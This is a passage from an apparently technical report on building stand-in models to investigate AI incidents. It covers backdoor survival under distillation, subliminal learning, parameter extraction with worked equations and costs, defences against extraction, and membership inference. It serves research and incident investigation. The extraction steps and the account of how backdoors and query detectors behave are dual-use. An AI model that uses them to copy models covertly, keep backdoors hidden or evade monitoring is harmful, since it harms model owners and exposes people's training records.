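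Much of that agreement had little to do with the particular teacher. Stanton and colleagues also distilled students from an independently trained teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Any two good classifiers agree on most photographs because both are usually right. An owner who reports a stand-in's fidelity should therefore also report how well a student of an unrelated teacher agrees with the original model, since only the difference between the two figures is due to distilling the original.

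The main obstacle seems to be the training process rather than a lack of data. After 300 passes through its training images, one student matched its teacher's predictions on only 79% of them, and after 5,000 passes it matched on 83%. Later work hasn't closed the gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, the students that gained most from distillation also tended to match their teachers best, but none matched perfectly.

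LLM students are usually much smaller than their teachers, which limits how often the two can agree. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled models of three to four billion parameters into models of about half a billion to one billion. In one set of runs, the teachers answered 57% of multiple-choice questions correctly and the students 37%, so they must have given different answers to at least 20% of the questions.

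### What the owner can choose

The owner may not need the original model's training data for distillation, though it is the obvious choice. Stanton and colleagues trained teachers on half of a photograph collection, then distilled students on the same half, on the other half or on both. Students distilled on the unseen half matched their teachers better than those distilled on the training half, and students distilled on both halves matched slightly better still. If this holds for other models, the hospital could use photographs it took after training the classifier instead of the training set, though these would still be patients' photographs.

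Public data avoids that problem, and it works if it resembles the original model's normal inputs. The 99% agreement for the tiny digit classifier came from public collections of handwritten characters. Random noise and unrelated images lowered agreement in the harder task.

The owner can also use synthetic transfer data, and can even have an LLM write its own, but this data may still contain private text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that models readily repeat examples from the later stages of their training, sometimes with only small changes.

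The owner also has to decide how many inputs should resemble the incident. Sumit and colleagues varied this number for a backdoor that made a model refuse ordinary requests. When 60 of 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, the smallest student didn't learn the backdoor. With 150, it refused 95% of triggered prompts, and 300 raised this only to 98%. The total stayed at 3,000, so it's unclear whether the number or the share of triggered prompts matters.

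A bigger student may match its teacher much better when both are LLMs, although it didn't in Stanton and colleagues' image experiments. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, distilled backdoored teachers into students of the same size and into smaller ones. With the most effective method, the same-size students refused 69% and 85.5% of triggered prompts, while the smaller ones refused 19% and 56.5%. But each same-size student also started from the same weights its teacher had before the researchers planted the backdoor, so size may not explain the whole difference.

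A student's starting weights can greatly affect how well it matches the teacher. Stanton and colleagues started some students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. With 25% of the teacher's weights, the student still matched the teacher poorly on the transfer data. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. But a student that starts so close to the teacher ends up nearly a copy of it, which the owner wants to avoid releasing. Agreement on test images was 77% whether the student started from the teacher's initial random weights or from different ones.

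If the original is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the owner can do better by starting the student from that public model. This gives the student much of the original's background without revealing any secret weights.

Before training anything, the owner should check that the saved original still shows the failure. Sumit and colleagues had to discard one set of runs because their software had silently replaced some of a teacher's weights with random numbers when reloading it. Afterwards they used a teacher only if it responded to at least 80% of triggered prompts and at most 20% of clean ones. Training models this small can take little computing. All their experiments, including the discarded ones, took about 300 hours on single graphics cards.

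### Probabilities or generated text

An LLM writes one token at a time, so the owner can train the student on the text that the original wrote or on the probabilities it gave to every possible token at each step. Unlike the text, the probabilities also show likely tokens that the software didn't pick, such as the start of a refusal. To match them, the student has to split text into largely the same tokens as the original, so in practice it usually comes from the same model family.

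Mansurov and colleagues compared the two methods using ordinary prompts and no examples of the backdoor. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.1% of triggered prompts on average, hardly more than before distillation, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 57.5%. These results are for the most successful of four triggers, which was made of words common in the transfer data, so a typical backdoor would probably carry over less well.

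Training on text alone worked much better when the transfer data included the trigger. In one of Sumit and colleagues' setups, students trained this way refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with 95% for students trained on both text and probabilities.

Because the owner trains the student, it can use the original model's output probabilities without showing them to anyone. The main reason to train on text alone is that a student trained on probabilities may learn more of what the owner wants to keep private.

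### Which failures survive

The best evidence on altered inputs still comes from Jagielski and colleagues, whose copies of a clothing classifier matched the original much less well on altered images than on ordinary ones. The owner can narrow this gap by adding altered images to the transfer data, but the result is then harder to interpret. Jailbreaks may carry over more easily, since Angell and colleagues found that training one LLM on another's harmless answers makes it vulnerable to more of the jailbreaks that work on the other.

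Ordinary backdoors mostly disappear if the transfer data doesn't contain the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) used six backdoored versions of a Llama 2 model as teachers, each of which answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. The triggers worked 10% to 93% of the time on the teachers but at most 6% of the time on the students, even though the students had trained on the teachers' probabilities. The triggers rarely occurred in the transfer prompts, so those probabilities contained almost no information about them. Sumit and colleagues also found that nothing carried over when they left the trigger out.

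If the owner includes the trigger, the backdoor often survives but changes. Sumit and colleagues used the string "tq" as the trigger and compared it with six similar strings, such as "zx", that should have no effect. A Llama teacher trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt refused every prompt that ended in "tq", but also 71% of prompts that ended in a control string. Its students refused 97% of prompts that ended in "tq" and 6% of those that ended in a control string. An investigator with only the student would conclude that the original's backdoor responds only to "tq", when it usually responds to similar strings too.

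Distillation can also change where the trigger works. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger "tq" at the end of prompts also refused 44% to 89% of prompts with it in the middle, depending on the run, but their students refused only 10% to 14%. A filter that removed the string from the ends of prompts would seem to fix the student almost completely but leave the original vulnerable to the trigger in the middle.

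Failures that affect many of a model's answers, such as a general tendency towards unsafe answers, should be easier to pass on than those that need a rare trigger, because they leave signs in more of the transfer data. Similarly, Mansurov and colleagues found that backdoors passed on less readily than knowledge of science questions, which passed to most students by either method.

Some traits even pass through data that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud and co-authors named subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which an LLM told to love cats continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes everything except the numbers. A student trained on the sequences then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

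Cloud and co-authors found the effect when teacher and student shared a starting model, but not when their starting models were independent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that a shared starting model isn't necessary, but helps a great deal when the student trains on text. Among small models with the same starting point, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among those was 35 percentage points. For models that differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. When students learned to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, those with a different starting model did about as well as those with the same one. Much of the preference then came through the probabilities of the animals' names, which is easier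 to explain.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student, a Qwen model, on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same system prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 1% under Qwen's default system prompt. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA), although Tang and colleagues produced it with full training in a different, much smaller model.

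These experiments involve harmless preferences, so they're weak evidence about unsafe behaviour. They still suggest that an owner distilling from text should start the student from the original's base model where possible, and that investigators should test the student with the system prompt used in its training. Otherwise they may miss a trait that the student has.

### When the student learns the failure by itself

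Including the incident's own inputs in the transfer data makes the reproduction circular. If the hospital trains a student on photographs that contain the attacker's pattern, labelled with the original model's wrong answers, the student may learn that the pattern means "benign". It would then fail as the original did, but only because the hospital trained it on those examples.

Sumit and colleagues tested for this by training students without a teacher. These students got the same 3,000 prompts with human-written answers, and a fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model refused prompts with the trigger than prompts with a control string.

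| Model family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 45.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.5 | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, random | 61.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama, at the end | 29.4 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma, random | 85.8 | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma, at the end | 86.6 | 80.5 | 77.1 |

For Llama and Gemma with the trigger at the end, the teacher contributed almost nothing, because 150 examples were enough to produce nearly the same behaviour from scratch. The distilled students still looked like excellent reproductions. The three Llama students had learned a backdoor of their own, and all ended up near 91 points although their teachers ranged from 9 to 61.

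The teacher mattered much more for Gemma with the trigger at random positions, and for Qwen with the trigger at the end. Even in those cases, the teacher may have helped without passing on its backdoor. Qwen students that learned only from the teacher's text trained on the same refusals to triggered prompts as students without a teacher, so the benefit must have come from the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a related model's style is easier for a model to learn than human writing, which may leave more capacity for learning the few poisoned examples.

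A student model usually doesn't inherit a backdoor unless the owner includes the trigger in its training data, and in that case it may have learned the backdoor independently. A stand-in is therefore poor evidence of how the backdoor got into the original. It can still be useful for practising detection or testing a filter, as long as somebody then checks the result on the original.

Attacks on inputs are easier to test, because the owner can make new ones. In the hospital's case, the student trains on some photographs with the attacker's pattern. The hospital then uses the attacker's method to make fresh patterns that fool the original, keeps them out of the transfer data, and tries them on the student. It also trains a comparison student on the same photographs with the doctors' labels, except that the altered ones which fooled the original keep the wrong label. Suppose these are the numbers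 of mistakes in 50 photographs of each kind (all invented):

| Photographs | Original | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's pattern on new photographs | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Fresh patterns made by the same method | 38 | 25 | 2 |
| Ordinary speckle | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both students learned the attacker's own pattern from the examples, so the result for that pattern is useless for comparing them. The fresh patterns fool the distilled student half the time and the comparison student almost never, so the distilled student probably shares the original's weakness. The speckle result rules out the possibility that any noise would fool the distilled student. If the fresh patterns had failed on both students, the hospital would have a model that reproduces the incident's outputs but is almost no help in explaining its cause.

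These checks take little effort compared with the harm a misleading stand-in could do, but they haven't been tested on real incidents of this kind. Sumit, De Muri and Mansurov all worked with backdoors planted for research, so they knew the cause in advance. In a reported incident, the owner may not know whether the student shares the cause, because it doesn't yet know the cause.

### How much capability a narrow student gives away

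An owner can't safely assume that a student trained only on inputs like those in the incident will be useless for anything else. In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiments, a student whose transfer data contained no 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they adjusted a single number, its bias for that label. Another student, trained only on 7s and 8s, correctly classified 87% of test images across all ten digits after a similar adjustment. The students learned what the missing digits look like from the original model's softened probabilities, which for a 7 include small values for the other digits.

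A stand-in for the hospital's three-label classifier could learn to recognise warts in the same way, from photographs of moles and melanomas. If the incident didn't involve warts, the hospital could drop that label before distilling. This would keep the stand-in from learning the label directly, though someone with a few photographs of warts might still be able to retrain it to recognise them.

Language models can also pass skills to other models through unrelated data. Mansurov and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher on school science questions, had it write number sequences, and trained a smaller Qwen model on the numbers. The student's score on new science questions rose from 50% to 56%, while the score of a student whose teacher had no extra training fell to 47%. The same method hardly changed the science scores of Gemma students, so the effect does not hold for all models.

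Jandial and colleagues measure what a student takes from its teacher by how much more accurate it is than a student trained without the teacher. Before releasing a stand-in, an owner can make the same comparison on the skills that make the original valuable. If the student started from a public model, that model's skills were already available to everyone. A large gain on tasks unrelated to the incident is a reason to try narrower transfer data or a smaller student, and then to repeat the tests with fresh attacks, because the failure may disappear along with the extra skill.

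## Copying the model from outside by querying it

An owner who refuses to make a stand-in may still sell access to the original model, and anyone who can query a model can try to copy it. Some extraction methods solve for the model's parameters, while others train a new model on its answers.

An investigator with query access should usually try the attack on the original model. A copy is worth making mainly for work that the service doesn't allow, such as calculating gradients, or for continuing after the owner withdraws the model. But the owner may have repaired the model by the time an outsider hears of an incident, and a copy made after the repair will imitate the repaired version.

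### Solving for the parameters

The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each of $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}.$$

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out that anyone who sees the exact probability can undo the last step:

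$$\log \frac{p(x)}{1 - p(x)} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in $d + 1$ unknowns (the $d$ weights and $\beta$), so $d + 1$ queries are enough to find them all, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a classifier uses two numbers, width and darkness, to estimate the probability that a lesion is malignant. Its output is 0.269 for the input (0, 0), 0.731 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 1). The log-odds of these probabilities are −1, 1 and 0, so the intercept $\beta$ is −1 and the weights are 2 and 1. After three queries, an outsider can calculate the classifier's output for any input, including one that an attacker has altered. For an incident involving such a simple model, the copy would meet even the strictest standard of faithfulness.

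Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic models with two labels using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. The number of queries depends on the number of input features, not the amount of training data, so even a model trained on a large dataset can be copied with very few queries.

Neural networks are harder to copy because the equations are not linear, so a solver has to search for parameters that fit the network's answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test records, but on only 94.3% of inputs drawn at random from all those the network could accept. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. An attacker's inputs may look nothing like the test records, so an investigator should pay attention to agreement on random inputs.

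### One layer of a language model

These methods don't work on LLMs, which are much bigger, take words instead of adjustable numbers as input, and have components that the equations can't handle. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer from each of several commercial models.

In its last step, an LLM multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$; Llama models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and an $h$ of 4,096 to 8,192. However many prompts someone tries, the lists of scores can vary in only $h$ independent directions, so counting those directions reveals $h$, the model's width. For one small public model, the count stopped growing at 2,048, its true width.

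The same scores reveal $W$, except for an unknown square matrix $G$. The uncertainty is unavoidable because

$$W g = (W G)(G^{-1} g),$$

so a model with last layer $WG$ gives identical answers if the rest of the model compensates. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows $G$ down to a rotation or reflection, and shows how to detect a bottleneck in the layer below.

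With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older models for under $20 in total. They estimated that recovering the last layer of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $8,000, but measured only its width, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they found were correct.

This was the first precise information that anyone had extracted from a commercial LLM, but it's nearly useless for reproducing an incident. In a Llama model with 65 billion parameters, the last layer holds about 262 million, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers, and nobody can run a prompt through the last layer alone. An investigator could at most compare widths to rule out a suspected base model, since fine-tuning normally leaves the width unchanged. Even that isn't certain, because an owner can add dummy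 dimensions to make a model look wider.

### Training a copy on the answers

The other approach doesn't try to find the original's parameters. As *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, the outsider sends $N$ queries $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to the original $f$ and picks the model that best matches the answers:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f'(x_i), f(x_i)\big),$$

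where $\ell$ measures how much two answers differ. This is distillation without the owner's help. The outsider sees only what the service returns, pays for every query, and has to find suitable inputs without knowing what the original was trained on.

Those inputs can be natural, such as public photographs or real users' prompts. Someone who has none can generate them. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) starts with random noise and trains a rough copy on the original's answers to it. It then uses the copy to create images that the copy classifies in chosen ways, queries the original with them, and trains the copy again. After many rounds the copy becomes accurate, whereas training on random images alone fails. This would let an outsider without any medical photographs copy the hospital's classifier. But the copy would have learned from artificial images, and there's little reason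 to expect it to treat the attacker's pattern as the original does.

The most careful comparison for LLMs is *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They used six methods to copy a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, with 1,000 queries per method. They measured fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts. On their scale, unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts 1.

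The copies scored between 0.07 and 0.35. The lowest-scoring copy was trained on short answers picked out of the original's text. It solved about as many test problems as the best of the others (61%), so a copy can have much of the original's ability without answering like it. Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 didn't reliably help, and fidelity fell sharply for two of the four methods tested.

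The table compares the cost of these attacks. In the first three rows, the researchers had trained the target models themselves.

| Target | Result | Queries | Cost or time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic models with two labels | All parameters | 41 on average | Under $0.10 at Google's prices | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Digit classifier on Amazon's service | Agreement on all tested inputs | 650 | 70 seconds | Tramèr and colleagues |
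| Decision tree on BigML's service | Agreement on all tested inputs | 4,013 | 35 minutes | Tramèr and colleagues |
| OpenAI's babbage | Last layer, up to $G$ | Under 40 million | $12 | Carlini and colleagues |
| A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Width only | Under 40 million | $800 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Copies with fidelity of 0.07 to 0.35 | 1,000 | – | Liu and colleagues |

### Whether anyone measures agreement on attacks

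To reproduce an incident, the copy has to fail on the inputs that made the original fail. Hardly any evaluation of extraction tests this.

Yuan and colleagues call their copies functionally equivalent to the original but judge them by accuracy on ordinary test images. Liu and colleagues measure fidelity on ordinary open-ended prompts. BERTScore would also be a poor measure for an attack. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" share nearly all their words and would probably score as similar, even though the first is a security failure and the second is a refusal.

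Of the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, only 12 report how often attacks made for the copy transfer to the original. The results aren't comparable, because the largest change researchers allowed to an image ranged from 0.01 in one paper to 0.9 in another, and attacks that make bigger changes transfer more easily. A high transfer rate can also mislead an investigator, because a copy whose only weakness is one the original shares could score 100% and still resist the attack used in the incident.

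Other faults make it hard to say which method is best. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the papers by what the attacker knows about the original's data, design and outputs, since a method that needs the original's training data isn't comparable with one that needs no data. The largest group of comparable papers contained at most 11 of the 47. Many papers also report only the maximum number of queries allowed, which may be far more than the attack needed. Thirty-eight of the papers used the same set of small photographs, CIFAR-10.

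The closest thing to a suitable measurement is still the test by Jagielski and colleagues on altered images of clothing. Their copies were made using the original model's training images. An outsider wouldn't normally have those images, so an outsider's copy would probably do worse.

An investigator could test the copy the way an owner would test a stand-in, using attacks that were not used to train it. But this requires repeatedly attacking a live service, and by then the investigator has already shown that the original is vulnerable.

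The investigator would also have to convince others that the copy came from the original. Liu and colleagues tested a method that compares two models' answers to diagnostic questions, but copies didn't consistently score as closer to the original than unrelated models did. A dated record of the queries and answers would be better evidence, and it wouldn't require a copy.

### Why a good copy defeats the purpose

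The other methods let the owner limit what it gives away, but a copy made by extraction is itself a leak. The more closely the copy matches the original, the more useful it is to the investigator and the more of the owner's investment it reproduces. Copying only the behaviour involved in the incident would reduce the loss, but even a model trained on that narrow behaviour can pick up wider skills.

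A copy also helps attackers. RAND's guide *Model Extraction* warns that they can use one as a "training range" to look for weaknesses before attacking the original. An investigator's copy would be just as useful to them if stolen, and an investigator is unlikely to guard it as carefully as the owner guards the original. A copy can also leak training data.

Owners have reason to be suspicious of anyone who collects answers in bulk. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed a campaign to copy its Claude models. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, put it at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A researcher's few thousand queries are a trivial loss by comparison, but the owner can't easily tell from the queries why someone is sending them.

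### How defences distort an honest reproduction

Owners defend their models against copying in ways that also affect investigators, including those who only want to try the attack on the original.

The simplest defence is to return less information. If a service returns only labels, the methods of Tramèr and colleagues can still copy over 99% of a model's behaviour, but they need up to 100 times as many queries. The investigator also loses information. Suppose the attacker's pattern lowers a lesion's probability of malignancy from 0.95 to 0.55. The label stays "malignant", so the investigator sees no effect, although a slightly stronger pattern would change the diagnosis. After the attack by Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI and Google restricted the features that had revealed token probabilities. Investigators can use those probabilities to check whether a model has changed since the incident.

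Owners can also monitor queries. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two detectors recognised a copying method that generates its own questions but mostly missed one that used existing prompts. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that looking for unusual queries is becoming unreliable because attackers often have data much like the original model's.

An honest investigator may look more suspicious than someone stealing the model. The campaign against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account. To rule out a success rate of 1%, an investigator needs about 380 attack runs and as many again for the controls, which makes 760 nearly identical queries, perhaps all from one account. If the model's owner closes the account, the investigation stops before it is finished. It's worse if the service quietly alters its answers to unusual queries, as some defences do. It might alter the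 answers for photographs with the attacker's pattern but not for those with ordinary speckle, and comparing the two would then measure the effect of the defence instead of the attack.

Cheng and colleagues propose a defence that replaces the original model with several models distilled from it and returns their average answer. Ordinary users should hardly notice the change. But if the owner introduces the defence after an incident, an investigator who queries the service is testing different models from the one that failed, and distilled models often don't share the original's failures.

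Other defences leave the top label alone and change the remaining probabilities. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a "nasty teacher", which learns to pick the right label while pushing its probabilities as far as possible from those of a normal model. One such teacher kept its accuracy of 77%. A small student model that would have reached 69% if trained alone scored 3% after learning from this teacher, while a larger one fell from 77% to 75%. An investigator would notice that the small student was a bad copy, but could easily mistake the larger one for a faithful copy.

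Antidistillation sampling changes the probabilities at the moment of answering, so the owner doesn't have to retrain the model. The owner keeps a small practice student and estimates, for each possible answer $y$, how much learning that answer would harm it. If this estimate is $\Delta(y)$, the service changes the original probability $p(y)$ to

$$\hat{p}(y) \propto p(y) \, e^{\lambda \Delta(y)},$$

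where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. In an LLM, this changes how often the software picks each token and therefore the text that users see. A measured rate of harmful answers then describes the model and the defence together. That is the right thing to measure if the defence was already running during the incident, and misleading if the owner added it later.

Ullah and Khojasteh adapted the method to classifiers. The original method changed many of the classifier's answers, starting with those where the top two labels were nearly tied. An attack that changes an image as little as possible tends to end in such a near-tie, so the defence could make a successful attack appear to fail, or a failed one appear to work. Their version, ADS-C, limits how much the probabilities change for each input so that the top label always stays the same. Student models trained on the altered probabilities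 still lost 13 to 30 percentage points of accuracy.

With ADS-C, an investigator who counts labels gets the correct success rate, but the probabilities are unreliable. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.94 for a mole, 0.04 for a melanoma and 0.02 for a wart. The service could return 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 instead. The answer is still "mole", but the investigator would think an attacker could most easily change it to "wart".

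On two sets of photographs, student models trained only on labels scored 17 and 30 points higher than those trained on the altered probabilities. An outsider who has to make a copy should therefore train one copy on labels and another on probabilities. If the copy trained on labels is more accurate, the service is probably distorting its probabilities.

### What the law and the contract allow

Oliynyk and colleagues write that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, and that an owner has no legal protection once a model leaks. The second claim is slightly too strong, because an owner can still sue someone who obtained the secret unlawfully. But a trade secret loses its protection when it becomes public, so publishing a copy of the model could end that protection permanently.

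Trade-secret law allows some copying. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets people learn a secret by studying or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they are under a valid legal duty not to. It's less clear how these rules apply to a model that customers can query but never possess.

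The contract may forbid copying the model even where the law allows it. Providers' terms of service commonly bar customers from reverse-engineering a model or training competing models on its answers. A stand-in built to study an incident doesn't compete with anything, but a ban on reverse engineering could still cover it, and could also count as the kind of duty that removes the EU's permission. An investigator who breaks the terms risks a lawsuit and, more immediately, a closed account. Opening accounts under false names to get around the terms would make their legal position much worse.

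A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who met certain conditions from lawsuits and account bans. The main argument for one is that an owner can otherwise prevent any outside check by refusing permission. Carlini and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models because they couldn't get advance permission for any other commercial ones. They also accepted conditions that a safe harbour could adopt: they deleted the data from the attack and, at OpenAI's request, didn't publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models.

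The argument for legal protection is much weaker for copying a model than for testing it. A test leaves the owner with the only copy, and the owner can fix whatever the test finds. Extraction creates a second copy that the owner can't recall, and anyone caught copying a model could claim to be investigating an incident. A sensible safe harbour would protect people who run a reported attack and its control experiments on the original model, with a query limit high enough to produce useful statistics. It would cover copying only if an independent body approved the copying in advance and held the copy. Protecting direct tests would also remove most of the honest reasons for making a copy.

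## How copies leak training data

A copy of a model can reveal whose records trained the original, even if the person who made the copy never saw those records. This applies to both an outsider's extracted copy and a stand-in the owner makes, because both learn from the original's answers. Some researchers have proposed distillation to protect training data, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed.

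### Routes from a record to a copy

LLMs sometimes repeat text they have memorised. If the original writes out a patient's notes while the owner is collecting answers for the transfer data, the student will train on those notes. The owner can search the answers for exact matches with the training data, but this will miss notes that the original has slightly reworded.

A training record can change a classifier's confidence about similar inputs, even though the classifier can't write out the record itself. Suppose one of the hospital classifier's training photographs shows a melanoma with an unusual blue tint. The classifier may then give every bluish lesion a slightly higher probability of being a melanoma. A student model trained to match these probabilities acquires the same tendency, although it never trained on that photograph.

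The transfer data can leak too. If it consists of newer patients' photographs, the stand-in has trained on those directly.

A copy also gives an attacker unlimited queries and access to the weights, whereas the owner of the original can cap queries, hide the probabilities and close suspicious accounts. If the transfer data is separate from the original's training data, the copy can't hold more information about the training records than the original does, because the original's answers are its only source of that information. Even then, an attacker who can get only a few labels from the original may well learn more from an unrestricted copy.

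### Testing for one record

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data by comparing how the model behaves with and without it. This can reveal something sensitive even to an attacker who already has the record, because a photograph's presence in the hospital's data shows that the person was a patient there.

The simplest test for whether a record was in the training data uses the model's loss on that record. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on, so the attacker guesses that a record with a low loss was in the training data. This often fails because an easy photograph has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

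The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and co-authors described in 2022, allows for this. The attacker trains many imitations of the target, called shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. Each shadow model gives the record's correct label a score. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from each half, and then compares how well the two distributions explain the target's score $s$:

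$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}.$$

Suppose the shadow models that trained on a patient's photograph give "melanoma" an average score of 4, and the others give it an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the hospital's stand-in gives it 4.5, then $\Lambda = e^{-0.125}/e^{-3.125} = e^3$, or about 20. An attacker who had thought it 50% likely that the photograph was in the training data would now think it 95% likely.

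Average accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. For example, suppose two attacks are each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first classifies 60% of each group correctly. The second identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it is only 52.5% accurate. The second is much worse for those 100 people, since the first gives an attacker only three-to-two odds about anyone.

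A better measure is the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack finds) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags). The false-positive rate has to be very low because most people aren't members. Suppose 1,000 of a region's 100,000 skin patients were in the hospital's training data. An attack that finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 100 members and 990 other people, so only 9% of the people it flagged would be members. An attack that finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01% would flag 50 members and about 10 other people, so 83% of the people it flagged would be members.

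Many papers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Like accuracy, the AUC can be close to the score from guessing even when an attack identifies a few people with near certainty.

### Membership attacks on distilled students

Advocates of distillation as a privacy defence argued that the student learns about the training data only through the teacher. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) on small photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and hospital records. They attacked the teacher's training data, the student's training data, and a dataset that both models had used.

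For the first test on photographs, the researchers removed 5,275 duplicates, then trained the teacher on 30,000 photographs and the student on 14,725 others. They tried two versions of LiRA. In the weaker version, the attacker trains shadow teachers on data similar to the teacher's and applies what they learn from them directly to the student. In the stronger version, the attacker also knows the transfer data, so they can distil a shadow student from each shadow teacher. The stronger version is realistic for a stand-in because an owner who wants others to trust the stand-in may publish its transfer data.

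Distillation made the stronger attack less successful on average, but it protected many records very little. The attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for 5% of the photographs, less than 5 points for 5% of the shopping records, and less than 4 points for 5% of the hospital records. A small fall matters most for records that were easy to detect before distillation. Jagielski and colleagues found that the most vulnerable records often gained little protection, and that records that were easy to detect from the teacher tended to remain easy to detect from the student. Other research has found that unusual records are the most vulnerable, so a patient with a rare lesion could be at nearly the same risk after distillation as before.

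To find out how the information reached the student, the researchers tried to tell which records the teacher had trained on, using only its answers to the transfer data. In one case, they used the teacher's answers about ten other photographs to tell with 73% accuracy whether it had trained on a picture of a red parrot. Only two of the ten showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher rate them as more bird-like.

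This attack needed 4,000 shadow models and was much weaker overall. On the photographs, it found only 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, ten times better than guessing. Attacking the finished student worked better than attacking the answers it had learned from, even though all its information about the records came from those answers. Training seems to combine many faint traces into one that is easier to detect, so an owner can't judge a student's safety from its transfer data alone.

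When the researchers put the duplicates back, so that some of the student's photographs nearly matched the teacher's, the matching records became easier to detect. Transfer data that doesn't overlap with the original model's training data therefore reduces the risk. It needn't make the stand-in less faithful, since Stanton and colleagues found that student models matched their teachers better when distilled on photographs their teachers hadn't been trained on.

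An attacker who can tamper with the teacher's training data can make the leak worse. Jagielski and colleagues added mislabelled copies of certain records to that data, which made those records easier to detect, including from the teacher's answers to the transfer data. If the incident was a data poisoning attack, the owner should consider whether the attacker was also targeting particular people's records.

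Distillation did little to protect the student's own training data. The test included three kinds of attacker: those who knew the exact teacher, those who knew it was one of a few models, and those who had only similar data to train their own teacher. Even the third kind could identify up to 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

When teacher and student used the same data, the attack worked slightly better the more the student relied on the teacher's answers instead of the original labels. Leaving out the label term may therefore make a stand-in leak slightly more, though it probably also makes the stand-in more faithful.

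The same attacks work on a copy that an outsider has extracted. The outsider can test the copy for a person's record without querying the original about that person, so the owner's query monitoring won't reveal the attack.

### Near-copies of training examples

Barbero and colleagues measured how much training data an LLM repeats, mainly using OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and let it write the rest. Developers add this marker in the later stages of training, so the model tends to continue with text like the questions and answers from those stages.

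They then compared embeddings to find the training example closest to each output. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, each scaled to length 1 as a vector, the similarity is $u \cdot v$. Barbero and colleagues counted any output with a similarity above 0.95 as memorised.

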